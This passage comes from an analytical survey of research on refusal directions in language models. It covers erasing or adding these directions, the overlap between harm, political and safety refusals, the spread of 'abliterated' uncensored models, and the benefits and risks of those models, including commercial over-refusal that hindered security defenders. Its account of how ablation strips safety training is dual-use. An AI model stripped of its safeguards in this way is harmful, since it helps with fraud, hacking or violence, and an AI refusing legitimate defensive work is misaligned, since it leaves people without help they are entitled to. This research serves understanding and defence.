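They then tested whether the path depends on how one finds the vector. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, they compared the difference in means with two trained vectors. One was trained to make a desired response more likely, and the other to make it more likely than an undesired one. The three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections they acted through overlapped by about 90%. The path found for one vector carried most of the effect of the others, while a random set of connections twice as large carried less than 10%.

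The difference in means is one of several vectors that can control refusal, and they all act on the same mechanism. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and reports several independent directions that can each mediate refusal. This finding and the claim that erasing one direction is enough can both be true. If a refusal depends on several signals together, losing any one of them can prevent it.

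The three vectors are less independent than they look. Cheng and colleagues trained two of them on examples of the model complying with harmful requests, which they produced by steering the model with the third, the difference in means. They also applied all three vectors at the layer where the difference in means worked best. Some of the overlap could come from these choices. A comparison of vectors trained on separately written answers, at different layers, would be more convincing.

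The study also looked at attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Attention scores determine how much each earlier token counts, and values determine what information comes from it. When Cheng and colleagues applied the steering vector but held all the scores at their unsteered levels, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. It lost 64% when they held the values at their unsteered levels instead. Steering toward refusal therefore works mostly by changing the information taken from earlier tokens, and depends little on changes in how much each token counts.

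Some algebra helps to explain this. Steering adds the same vector s at every token. An attention head (one of the units that carry out attention in a layer) takes a weighted average over tokens, and a weighted average of identical vectors is the same vector, wherever the weights fall. Leaving aside a normalization step that changes only its length, the vector's direct contribution to the output of a head is

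c × (s ⊙ γ)W

Here γ is a fixed list of scaling weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, W is the head's fixed value-and-output matrix, and c is a positive number that depends on the prompt. The prompt can therefore change the size of the contribution but not its direction.

Because the contribution always points the same way, Cheng and colleagues could identify the words it makes more likely. In Gemma 2 2B, one head raised the probability of words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", while others did so for "never" and "malignant". The researchers chose these examples from the 20 highest-ranked tokens for each head, so the lists look tidier than the raw output. Still, the words concern both refusing and harm, and the researchers conclude that refusal steering mixes the two concepts.

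Their study covers three fairly small models and one steering layer per model. They didn't closely examine the MLPs, the other main type of component, which process each token separately. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs reduced steering by about 45%, so a large part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

### Harm or declining?

Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does. They make no claim about what it represents, and acknowledge that it could represent something like harm or danger. Their experiment can't separate harm from refusal, because it compared harmful requests that were all refused with harmless requests that were all answered.

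The difference in means can be split into two steps:

refused harmful − answered harmless = (refused harmful − answered harmful) + (answered harmful − answered harmless)

The first bracket contains only harmful requests, so it mainly reflects whether the model declines. The second contains only requests the model answers, so it mainly reflects whether the request is harmful. Arditi's direction is the sum of these two differences, and the method doesn't determine how much each contributes.

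Joad and colleagues measured some of these pieces in Gemma-2-9B. They found the direction separating refused from answered requests, first among harmful requests and then among harmless ones. The first had a cosine of about 0.47 with the standard direction, and the second only about 0.10. Noise can't account for the low figure, because estimates of the second direction from separate halves of the data agreed fairly well (0.77). A direction that captured only refusal should have matched both closely, so the standard direction seems to also reflect, to a large extent, whether a request is harmful.

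This comparison isn't perfect either, because the researchers sorted requests by how the model responded. Harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses, and harmless requests that it refuses probably look dangerous. Behavioral evidence also points the other way, since refusals of harmless requests fell almost to zero as well when Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction. Two kinds of refusal can have nearly perpendicular averages and still depend on the same signal at some point before the response.

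Arditi and colleagues also found that the direction they had estimated in chat models is more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones in the corresponding base models, which is another hint that the direction is related to harm. Base models sometimes refuse, but they have not had the post-training that systematically teaches refusal. Post-training may therefore link refusal to a distinction that the model had already learned from text.

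But the refusal direction can't contain all of a model's information about harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS that separates harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. Its cosine with the refusal direction is 0.16. On the geometry alone, erasing the refusal direction would leave almost 99% of the gap between the two groups. The two directions may be so distinct because they arise at different token positions. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found their harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and their refusal direction at the tokens that follow it, just before the model's response.

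### From one direction to every refusal

Many people expect this kind of edit to remove refusals regardless of the reason for them, so that ablating a direction estimated from requests about weapons would also remove refusals about Tiananmen.

1. The estimate depends only on which requests the model refused and which it answered. The reasons for refusing never enter the calculation.
2. The direction therefore captures the act of declining, whatever the reason.
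3. Political refusals rely on the same act of declining.
4. Ablation removes the direction from every activation, whatever the request is about.
5. So ablating a direction estimated from harmful requests also stops political refusals.

The claim about ablation is sound, because nothing in h − (h·r)r depends on the subject of the request. The claim about the calculation is also true, but it supports the next step less well than it seems to. Although no one labels the requests with reasons for refusal, all the refused requests were harmful, so they shared a reason. Comparing refused requests about politics, crime and medical advice with answered requests on the same subjects would have made a much stronger case that the direction represents declining itself, whatever the reason.

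The argument might hold without that step. Suppose the direction represents something closer to "this is forbidden" than to "I decline". Removing it would still end political refusals if the model had learned to treat censored subjects as another kind of forbidden content. This is quite possible for Chinese models, because the Chinese national standard lists subversion of state power under the same heading as violence and pornography, and a company could easily train refusals of all three together. A model that had learned its political refusals separately, as stock replies to particular subjects, might keep them after the edit.

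The argument then depends on whether political refusals rely on the same signal as safety refusals, and the experiments on harmful requests provide no evidence about that. In Frank's terms, harmful requests and censored subjects must share their routing, even if the model detects them separately. Ko's comparison, in which an edited Qwen model stopped refusing questions about 1989, fits this explanation, but it also fits one in which political refusals have a separate direction that overlaps with the erased one enough for the edit to weaken them. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to estimate a direction from political refusals, compare it with the direction for harmful requests, and see which refusals stop when they erase each one.

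## Tools that remove all refusals at once

Hobbyists began removing political refusals within weeks of Arditi and colleagues' forum post, before researchers had established whether political and safety refusals share a direction. On June 9, Willison (2024) linked to an analysis by Leonard Lin, a developer who had spent the weekend studying censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2 and had tried the post's method on it.

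*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that releases of "uncensored" models were already accelerating in mid-2023, before this method existed. Hobbyists could make such a model by training an existing one further on examples from which they had deleted the refusals, whereas erasing a direction requires no further training.

### A weekend with Qwen2

In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Lin (2024) wanted to know whether Qwen2 would be a good starting point for building other models. Lin used two chatbots to help write questions about Tiananmen Square, the Uyghurs, ways around China's internet controls and similar subjects. Lin kept about 95 that the 7-billion-parameter version reliably refused in English, so the initial refusal rate was close to 100%. Erasing a refusal direction lowered the rate to about 20%.

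Many of the new answers were no more informative than the refusals. The original model had refused over 80% fewer questions in Chinese than in English, but its Chinese answers often gave the official position. The edited model did the same in English, and called the internment camps in Xinjiang "a complete lie". Lin advised people who mind this to avoid the chat versions of Chinese models. A model that other developers trained from Qwen2's base version didn't seem to have the problem, which suggests that much of it came from Alibaba's post-training.

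Lin adapted existing code for a method that Arditi and colleagues had developed on harmful requests, but didn't report which requests the direction for Qwen2 came from. If it came from harmful requests, the drop to 20% suggests that political and safety refusals share a signal, but if it came from the censored questions, the drop shows only that political refusals have a direction that can be erased.

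### One word for two kinds of refusal

Lin treats safety training and state censorship both as forms of bias. Lin writes that most chat models are aligned for "safety" with "Western moral biases", while Chinese models have biases that their government requires. Lin takes no position on where developers should draw the line, but others who remove refusals call both kinds censorship. The developer of one popular program advertises "fully automatic censorship removal", and people use it on American models as well as Chinese ones. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of the practice, describes a version of a French model that Venice.ai commissioned, with a reported "censorship refusal rate" of 2.2%. Chinese rules don't apply to a French developer, so "censorship" here must mostly mean ordinary safety training.

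Researchers who study these models tend to make the opposite simplification. 10a Labs defines "uncensoring" as the removal of safety guardrails. Sokhansanj tested modified models on 50 "unsafe" prompts, some from Chinese regulations. The prompts include requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence and for instructions for making methamphetamine, and complying with either counts as a loss of safety. Under the human rights standard that the Oversight Board uses, a model should write the poem.

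Both sets of terms make removing all refusals at once seem more coherent than it is. Someone who wants a model that will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown usually gets one that will also help with fraud, because its makers tried to remove every refusal they could.

### How many modified models there are

Most of these models are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Sokhansanj searched it for names and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored", and by September 9, 2025 had found 8,608 repositories (a repository usually holds one model) from 1,303 accounts. These repositories made up less than half a percent of the site's total and had at least 43.1 million downloads combined. By comparison, one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. One person may download the same model many times, so the number of downloads isn't the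 number of users.

The search terms included "roleplay", which describes a use and doesn't necessarily mean that anyone had removed refusals. 10a Labs tried to filter out irrelevant results by having GPT-5 classify all 17,727 repositories, which were published between January 2024 and early March 2026. GPT-5 rejected 30% of them. Of the remaining 12,360, only 3,471 were original modified models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, which run on cheaper hardware, and the rest were blends of several models or training datasets. No human checked the classifications, so the error rate is unknown.

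According to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, identified 11,000 uncensored models by extrapolating from a small set. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, gives a lower count because it includes only models made by erasing refusal directions. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of these in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

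All these sources agree that the number of modified models has grown quickly. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original modified models a month until November 2025, when a new program reduced the work to a single command. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. The program accounted for just over half of the new models in early 2026, so the number made by other means seems to have increased too.

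Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of newly modified repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs think the rise mostly reflects the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, rather than a growing desire to remove Chinese censorship, and their data support this. The most prolific modifier of Chinese models takes 61% of its starting models from China, but two other leading producers take 83% and 69% of theirs from Western companies.

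The label "uncensored" also somewhat overstates what these models do. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found that they complied at least partly with 80.0% of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. (A preliminary version of the study reported 74.1% for the modified models.) The five weren't the originals of all 20, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but the difference is too large to dismiss. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions showed one of the biggest differences, from almost none to more than 75%. Compliance with requests for biased content differed least.

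The study provides less evidence about political refusals. It included only two modified models derived from DeepSeek's, which complied with 74% of the prompts based on Chinese rules and 50% of the general ones. The prompts based on Chinese rules also included some that most developers would want a model to refuse, such as one about hacking a government database.

### Selling access to a modified model

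On August 31, 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had released that month. The startup takes its name from the community's term for erasing refusal directions. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and recommends the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. Nothing in the pitch Wright describes concerns Chinese political censorship.

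The company keeps some refusals, despite what its slogan suggests. A spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. In August, the federal government had introduced voluntary safety checks for new models but exempted open ones. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market in modified versions of existing models.

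Much of that market already existed. Thousands of modified models were available for free, and Venice.ai was selling access to several. But 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs survey hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer, while GLM-5.3's predecessor has about 753 billion. A hosted service lets customers use a model of that size without owning the hardware to run it. The company can also refuse a customer or block a request, which nobody can do once someone has downloaded the weights.

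### What the edit costs in ability

Abliteration says that GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding skills "carry over unchanged". That is a seller's claim, but Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, reached a similar conclusion with its own refusal-ablated version of GLM-5.3 and reported the results on September 29. According to the summary in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026), scores on three public safety tests fell from about 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of capability.

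Independent evidence is more limited. Lin ran a general benchmark on Qwen2 before and after the edit, and the overall score fell from 0.4345 to 0.4285. Lin called this negligible, which is probably right, but the test was too small to detect a modest loss. The programming score fell from 1.0 to 0.0 while the mathematics score rose from 0.756 to 0.844, and changes that large suggest that some parts of the test contained very few questions.

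Sokhansanj found that 0.6% of the modified models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, such as endless repetition, while the unmodified models returned no errors. Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove safety training without sacrificing capability. The experiment can't support such a broad conclusion, because it used only unsafe prompts and didn't test whether the modified models had become worse at arithmetic, translation or recalling facts.

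These general benchmarks also contain few questions about politically sensitive subjects, so a model's score can stay the same even if it makes more false statements about the subjects it was edited to discuss. Qwen2, for example, declined to discuss the camps in Xinjiang before the edit and denied that they existed after it.

### What people gain

Over-refusal causes practical problems, especially in security work. In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an attacker had used an autonomous AI agent to break into some of its internal systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that leading commercial models refused to help analyze the logs, which contained real attack commands, because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run without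 sending the data to another company. The incident is good evidence that over-refusal can hinder defenders, but GLM-5.2 solved the problem, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone had removed its refusals.

Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism center that the US government supports, said police might use them to simulate possible attacks. Both also warn about the dangers of these models, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits.

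The argument that these models give people access to suppressed history is based more on what the models can do than on evidence of how people use them. In Ko's comparison, a modified Qwen model no longer refused questions about 1989. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that use or recommend uncensored models. Of these, 109 were built on models from the producer that favors Chinese originals. Those 109 had received over a third of all the "stars" that users give to projects they like, and Chinese-language chat applications were prominent among them. This suggests some demand from Chinese speakers, but it doesn't show that they ask about politics.

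Removing refusals can also help people study bias, because a refusal hides what a model would otherwise have written. The unedited Qwen2 sometimes gave the official account of Xinjiang in English, but it always refused Lin's English question about the detention camps. After the edit, it denied in English that the camps existed, as it did in Chinese. Such false answers are useful to researchers studying bias because they show what the model has learned to say.

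The developer of the one-command program makes a more political argument, telling NPR that a "very small set of entities" currently decides what AI may say, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Anyone who objects to the Chinese government's control over what models say about Tiananmen should take the first point seriously, but it doesn't follow that every restriction is equally objectionable.

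### What people risk

The same developer compares a model to a search engine, which criminals use along with everyone else. The comparison works better for information that is already easy to find than for models that can carry out difficult tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they add that defenders can also benefit from its abilities. Hunter worries about encouragement as well as information, since some modified models respond cheerfully to a plan for violence, and an isolated person might find that persuasive.

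Evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. It also describes a cybercrime forum where one user recommended a program that removes refusals to another who wanted help with scam calls. Neither example shows that a modified model made a crime possible. But private use leaves few traces, so the lack of documented cases isn't very reassuring.

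10a Labs came closest to measuring harmful use. They classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include merely offensive material. The count may also miss harmful tools, because a criminal with a working tool has little reason to publish it on GitHub. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to how often people use these models for harm.

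Mistakes here are hard to correct because a developer can't restore refusals in copies people already have. Removing a modified model from a website does little, because other people have made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original. One account that had published 936 of these copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that the models are still available elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

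Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so acting against a few distributors would have more effect than acting against the roughly 1,000 people who edit models. Doing so would also affect everyone who relies on those distributors for legitimate work, including people who want a model that will discuss censored history. The developer of the one-command program is already preparing to keep it available if the large sites remove modified models.

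## Different kinds of refusal and their directions

Community tools mostly erase a direction estimated from harmful requests, yet people expect the edit to stop refusals of every kind. Besides refusing harmful or political requests, a model may decline because it can't process audio, because the question leaves out necessary information, or because the user has asked about its childhood. Researchers have compared these refusals with safety refusals in some detail and found that models have several refusal directions, none of which accounts for every refusal. Adding one direction is still usually enough to make a model refuse, and erasing one can stop most refusals of harmful requests.

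### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues estimated a refusal direction from each of 11 sets of prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six sets concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that need abilities the model lacks or that treat it as a person, and two contain incomplete requests or ones with no definite answer. The last set consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous. None of the 11 sets is devoted to censored political subjects.

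These are the cosines between five of the directions in Gemma:

| | Hate speech | Crime | Professional advice | Missing ability | Incomplete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Professional advice | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Missing ability | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Incomplete request | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1 |

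Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, and the median across all 55 pairs of directions is 0.57. But 26 pairs are above 0.6 and 11 are below 0.4. The directions roughly form two groups, one for prompts that are or look dangerous and one for prompts the model can't properly answer. Of the 26 pairs with high cosines, 22 are within a group, while 10 of the 11 pairs with low cosines are across groups.

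Some of this difference may have little to do with refusal. A request for help with a burglary and a request to describe a missing photograph differ in subject and wording, as well as in the reason for declining. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed much of the difference in subject and wording in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* by writing 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. For example, a question about finding someone's phone number might name a person who doesn't exist, so the model can't know the answer, or a real person whose number is private, so the model shouldn't give it. Each of these prompts has a nearly identical counterpart that the model can safely answer.

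Using matched prompts, Son and colleagues found a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for "can't know" and "shouldn't say" in six models (three ordinary chat models and a further-trained version of each). Joad and colleagues found cosines of only 0.30 to 0.69 between the missing-ability set and the six safety sets. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Son and colleagues report the cosine at the layer where the directions agree most. Still, differences in topic seem likely to make refusals look more distinct than they are.

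Son and colleagues also divided each direction into a part common to both and a remainder at right angles to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These figures sound like additional evidence that the common part dominates, but they follow from the cosine c alone:

common part = √((1 + c)/2), remainder = √((1 − c)/2)

Even two directions at right angles would have a "common part" of 0.71 by this measure, so the cosine itself is the better guide.

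One of their probes, trained to tell safety refusals from their harmless counterparts, also classified 80 to 86% of the "can't know" prompts correctly. A probe trained on the "can't know" prompts classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The safety probe thus seems to rely partly on a fairly general signal of refusal, and the other probe on a signal more specific to missing knowledge. Probes only read activations, though, so this doesn't show that the general signal causes the refusals.

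### Adding is easier than erasing

Joad and colleagues tested their directions by adding them to activations while the models processed 200 harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma, strong steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more than 90% of both kinds of prompt. That result alone is weak evidence that the directions work in the same way, because any two interventions that make a model refuse nearly everything will look alike.

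Weaker steering is more informative. Steering along the crime direction led to refusals of 98% of harmful prompts and 66% of harmless ones. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led to refusals of 100% and 66%, but needed twice the strength. So different directions offer much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, though some reach it at lower strength. The one clear exception was the incomplete-request direction in Qwen, which left both rates near their starting level of 50%.

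The wording of the refusal does change. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the incomplete-request direction replied that it couldn't understand the question, and along the missing-ability direction it said that it had no body. When a language model sorted Gemma's refusals by type, all of those along the missing-ability direction cited the model's limitations, while 56 to 100% of those along the safety directions cited harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which sometimes gave safety reasons even along non-safety directions.

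Erasing a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. When Joad and colleagues erased a safety direction in Gemma, the model stopped refusing the prompts about hate speech and crime altogether, but still refused 34 to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety sets. Gemma had refused all of these prompts before the edit, so the edit also removed more than half of the non-safety refusals. Llama and Qwen still refused 11 to 49% of the non-safety prompts. Those figures are harder to interpret because the researchers had chosen the prompts by what Gemma refused, and the other two models may have answered some of them even before the edit.

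Success also depended heavily on which prompts the erased direction came from. In Gemma, erasing any one of the 11 directions from individual prompt sets removed no more than about 14% of refusals across a pooled test. Yet adding any of them caused refusals, so a direction can be sufficient for refusal without being necessary for it.

Joad and colleagues report that a direction estimated from all 11 sets together worked much better, removing 70 to 87% of refusals, and they take this as evidence of a large shared component. But in their detailed results, directions from evenly mixed sets removed only 27 to 46% on average, depending on the model and the size of the mix. The 70 to 87% figures match the best results from other ways of choosing prompts, and the 87% in Qwen matches the result for a direction estimated from a single safety dataset. Some directions clearly suppress many kinds of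 refusal, which supports the idea of a shared component, but the experiment doesn't show that mixing the kinds makes them effective.

### A shared core of features

To find out what the directions have in common, Joad and colleagues broke activations into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of directions from a large fixed collection:

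activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and each z is the amount of that direction in the activation. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation accurately while setting nearly all the amounts to zero. The entries in the collection are called features, and many respond to something a person can recognize, such as requests for medical advice. The collection for Gemma has 16,384 features.

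The researchers looked for features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering along the average direction of just ten of these features raised refusals much as the original directions had. Random features had a much weaker effect. The refusal features could also largely reconstruct the original directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

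They then listed the 1,000 highest-ranked features for each of the 11 sets and compared the lists. They report that roughly 880 features appear in all 11 lists, while others appear in only a few and relate to a particular subject or style, such as legal disclaimers. This would explain how directions can differ but have similar effects, since each would be a different mixture of mostly the same features.

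The core can't be that large, however. Any feature on all 11 lists is also shared by every pair of lists, and some pairs share only 731 features. The core therefore has at most 731 to 787 features, depending on the layer.

Even the corrected figure probably exaggerates how much the refusals share. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports an average of about 91 active features at a time in a Gemma autoencoder of the same size. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many features that barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones, and the lists could overlap mainly on those. The harmless prompts in ten of the 11 sets also came from the same source, which makes the lists more alike.

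Labels for individual features also need caution. GPT-4 labeled one shared feature as commissioned messages that harm the public when given examples from all the sets, but as a request for an unsupported medium when given only requests beyond the model's ability. The feature may respond to something more general than either label.

### Cones and independence

Joad and colleagues found different directions by changing the prompts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead searched for directions that had particular effects on the model. They started from random directions and adjusted each one until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, while erasing it stopped refusals of harmful requests and left answers to harmless ones mostly unchanged.

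Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones. If east and north on the earlier map both control refusal, the cone consists of every direction between them, such as northeast, because each is a mixture of east and north in positive amounts. West and south are outside the cone because moving that way would weaken refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions, though larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

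A cone with several dimensions doesn't imply several mechanisms. Erasing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the amount of the other unchanged at the point of the edit, but later layers compute new values from the edited activations. When Wollschläger and colleagues erased either of two perpendicular refusal directions, activations in later layers also pointed less strongly along the other.

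They therefore proposed a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if erasing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged through all the layers tested. They found several refusal directions that nearly passed. Each new direction had less effect than the ones before it, but erasing several together stopped more refusals than erasing one. This suggests that the directions act on partly separate mechanisms.

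The main weakness is that the researchers trained all the directions on the same target responses, which they had produced by steering and ablating the model with the ordinary difference in means. More varied targets might reveal mechanisms that differ more from one another. The search can also find directions that the model rarely uses on its own, although the researchers showed that specially constructed text could weaken the signal along one of them.

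### Recognizing harm and declining

Some of the differences among refusal directions may come from the reason for refusing rather than the refusal itself. Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), using harmful requests that models answer and harmless ones they refuse. The activations for harmful requests that a model answers should resemble those for other harmful requests if activations represent harm, or those for other answered requests if activations represent refusal.

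Activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it grouped by whether the model would refuse. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides.

Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that effect doesn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction affects the response.

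It is unclear whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline. When asked whether a request to make a bomb is harmful, the model usually answers "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", so the model wrongly called the request harmless instead of declining to answer. In a discussion below the forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't a true refusal. One of the researchers then suggested that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making words with a refusing sense more likely.

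The post also reports that harmfulness directions vary by the type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Joad and colleagues found refusal directions that varied by category, which seems to conflict with this. But each of their directions mixes a reason for declining with the act of declining, and the reasons could account for much of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests left its internal signal of harm largely unchanged. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests and still distinguish them from harmless ones. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposes training that links them.

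### Refusing because of an instruction

A model can also refuse a harmless request because a developer has told it to. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues compared such refusals with safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They measured how many directions it takes to control each kind, and counted a kind as one-dimensional if a single direction can both cause and stop it and further directions add little.

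Safety refusals were one-dimensional in both models, and several different directions worked about equally well. Refusals that followed an instruction to decline every request were much harder to stop. Erasing five directions at once had little effect on them in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made many responses incoherent. Erasing the safety directions also did little to stop the instructed refusals. This fits Arditi and colleagues' finding that edited Llama-2 models still largely followed a cautious system prompt.

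The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because Wang and colleagues estimated the safety directions from prompts before the model had responded, but the other directions from text that already included a refusal or an answer. The other directions may represent what a completed refusal looks like, rather than what leads a model to refuse. Five directions may therefore have failed because of how the researchers estimated them, and a better method might find one or two that work. The safety directions' small effect on instructed refusals still matters, because they worked well on safety refusals.

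Khindkar and Povarova studied a case between these two, in which Gemma-2-9B declines to reveal its system prompt. The direction separating questions about the system prompt from ordinary questions had a cosine of 0.25 with the direction for harmful requests. They fitted each direction with only ten prompts of each type, so the cosine means little without an intervention to test it.

The interventions did partly separate the two kinds of refusal. Switching off autoencoder features associated with harmful requests reduced refusals of those requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals to reveal the system prompt stayed at 100%. Switching off features associated with the system prompt reduced refusals to reveal it from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%.

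The second result is weaker than it looks, because the edit mostly changed how the model avoided the question. A language model classified the same outputs as formal refusals, evasive answers or neither. With the edit, formal refusals to reveal the system prompt fell from 65% to 40%, evasions rose from 35% to 50%, and only 10% of the responses were neither. Political refusals call for the same care, because a state-aligned answer can replace a refusal without giving the user any more information.

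Adding the harm direction also changed Gemma's wording. The model still declined to reveal its system prompt, but it used safety-related words and phrases about four times as often. Adding random directions produced no such increase. The phrases counted include "I cannot provide", so part of the change is a shift toward standard refusal language.

### Many reasons, one decision

Different kinds of refusal have different directions, but adding almost any of these directions makes a model refuse almost anything. A small example shows how both findings can be true, though they seem to conflict.

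Suppose an activation has two entries, one for harm and one for missing knowledge. A harmful request gives (5, 0), an unanswerable one gives (0, 5), and an ordinary one gives (0, 0). A later part of the model adds the two entries, and the model declines if the total exceeds 4. The refusal directions for harm and missing knowledge are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine between them is zero.

Adding 5 units along either direction makes the model decline an ordinary request, so the two directions are equally able to cause refusal. Erasing the harm direction turns the harmful request's (5, 0) into (0, 0), so the model answers it but still declines the unanswerable request. A direction estimated from both kinds of request together is (0.71, 0.71). Erasing this combined direction changes (5, 0) to (2.5, −2.5) and (0, 5) to (−2.5, 2.5). The coordinates in each pair now add up to zero, so the model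 declines neither request.

Different directions can therefore feed one decision, so finding different directions doesn't show that each kind of refusal is controlled separately. It may still be possible to remove one kind on its own, since someone can erase one reason for refusing and leave the others. Unlike the directions in the example, those in real models overlap. This would explain why erasing the safety direction in Gemma also stopped more than half of the non-safety refusals.

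This is the most plausible reading of the evidence on trained refusals, but researchers disagree about the order of the steps. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model represents the harm in a request first and then the refusal. Son and colleagues found that the directions for their two kinds of refusal were most similar in the early to middle layers, with specialized signals emerging later. They concluded that a model computes the decision to refuse before the grounds for it. Both could be right if the model detects a reason to refuse, then computes the decision, and then produces wording that suits the reason. Instructed refusals fit this account less well because they survive edits that stop safety refusals, so a different mechanism may produce them.

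### What this predicts for political refusals

None of these studies focuses on political refusals, but their results suggest three possibilities. Political and safety refusals may share a direction, may have different directions that contribute to a single decision to refuse, or may affect the response through separate mechanisms.

| Arrangement | Cosine between the two directions | Erasing the safety direction | Erasing the political direction | Can erasing one direction stop both? |
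|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Near 1 | Stops both kinds | Stops both kinds | Yes |
| Different reasons, one decision | Low to high | Stops safety refusals and perhaps some political ones | Stops political refusals and perhaps some safety ones | Yes |
| Separate routes | Usually low | Leaves political refusals | Leaves safety refusals | No |

To distinguish the last two arrangements, researchers need to look for a direction whose erasure stops both kinds of refusal, or check whether erasing one direction weakens the other in later layers. A low cosine similarity isn't enough, because it is consistent with both arrangements. Making the model refuse by adding the political direction isn't enough either, because that could happen under any of the three.

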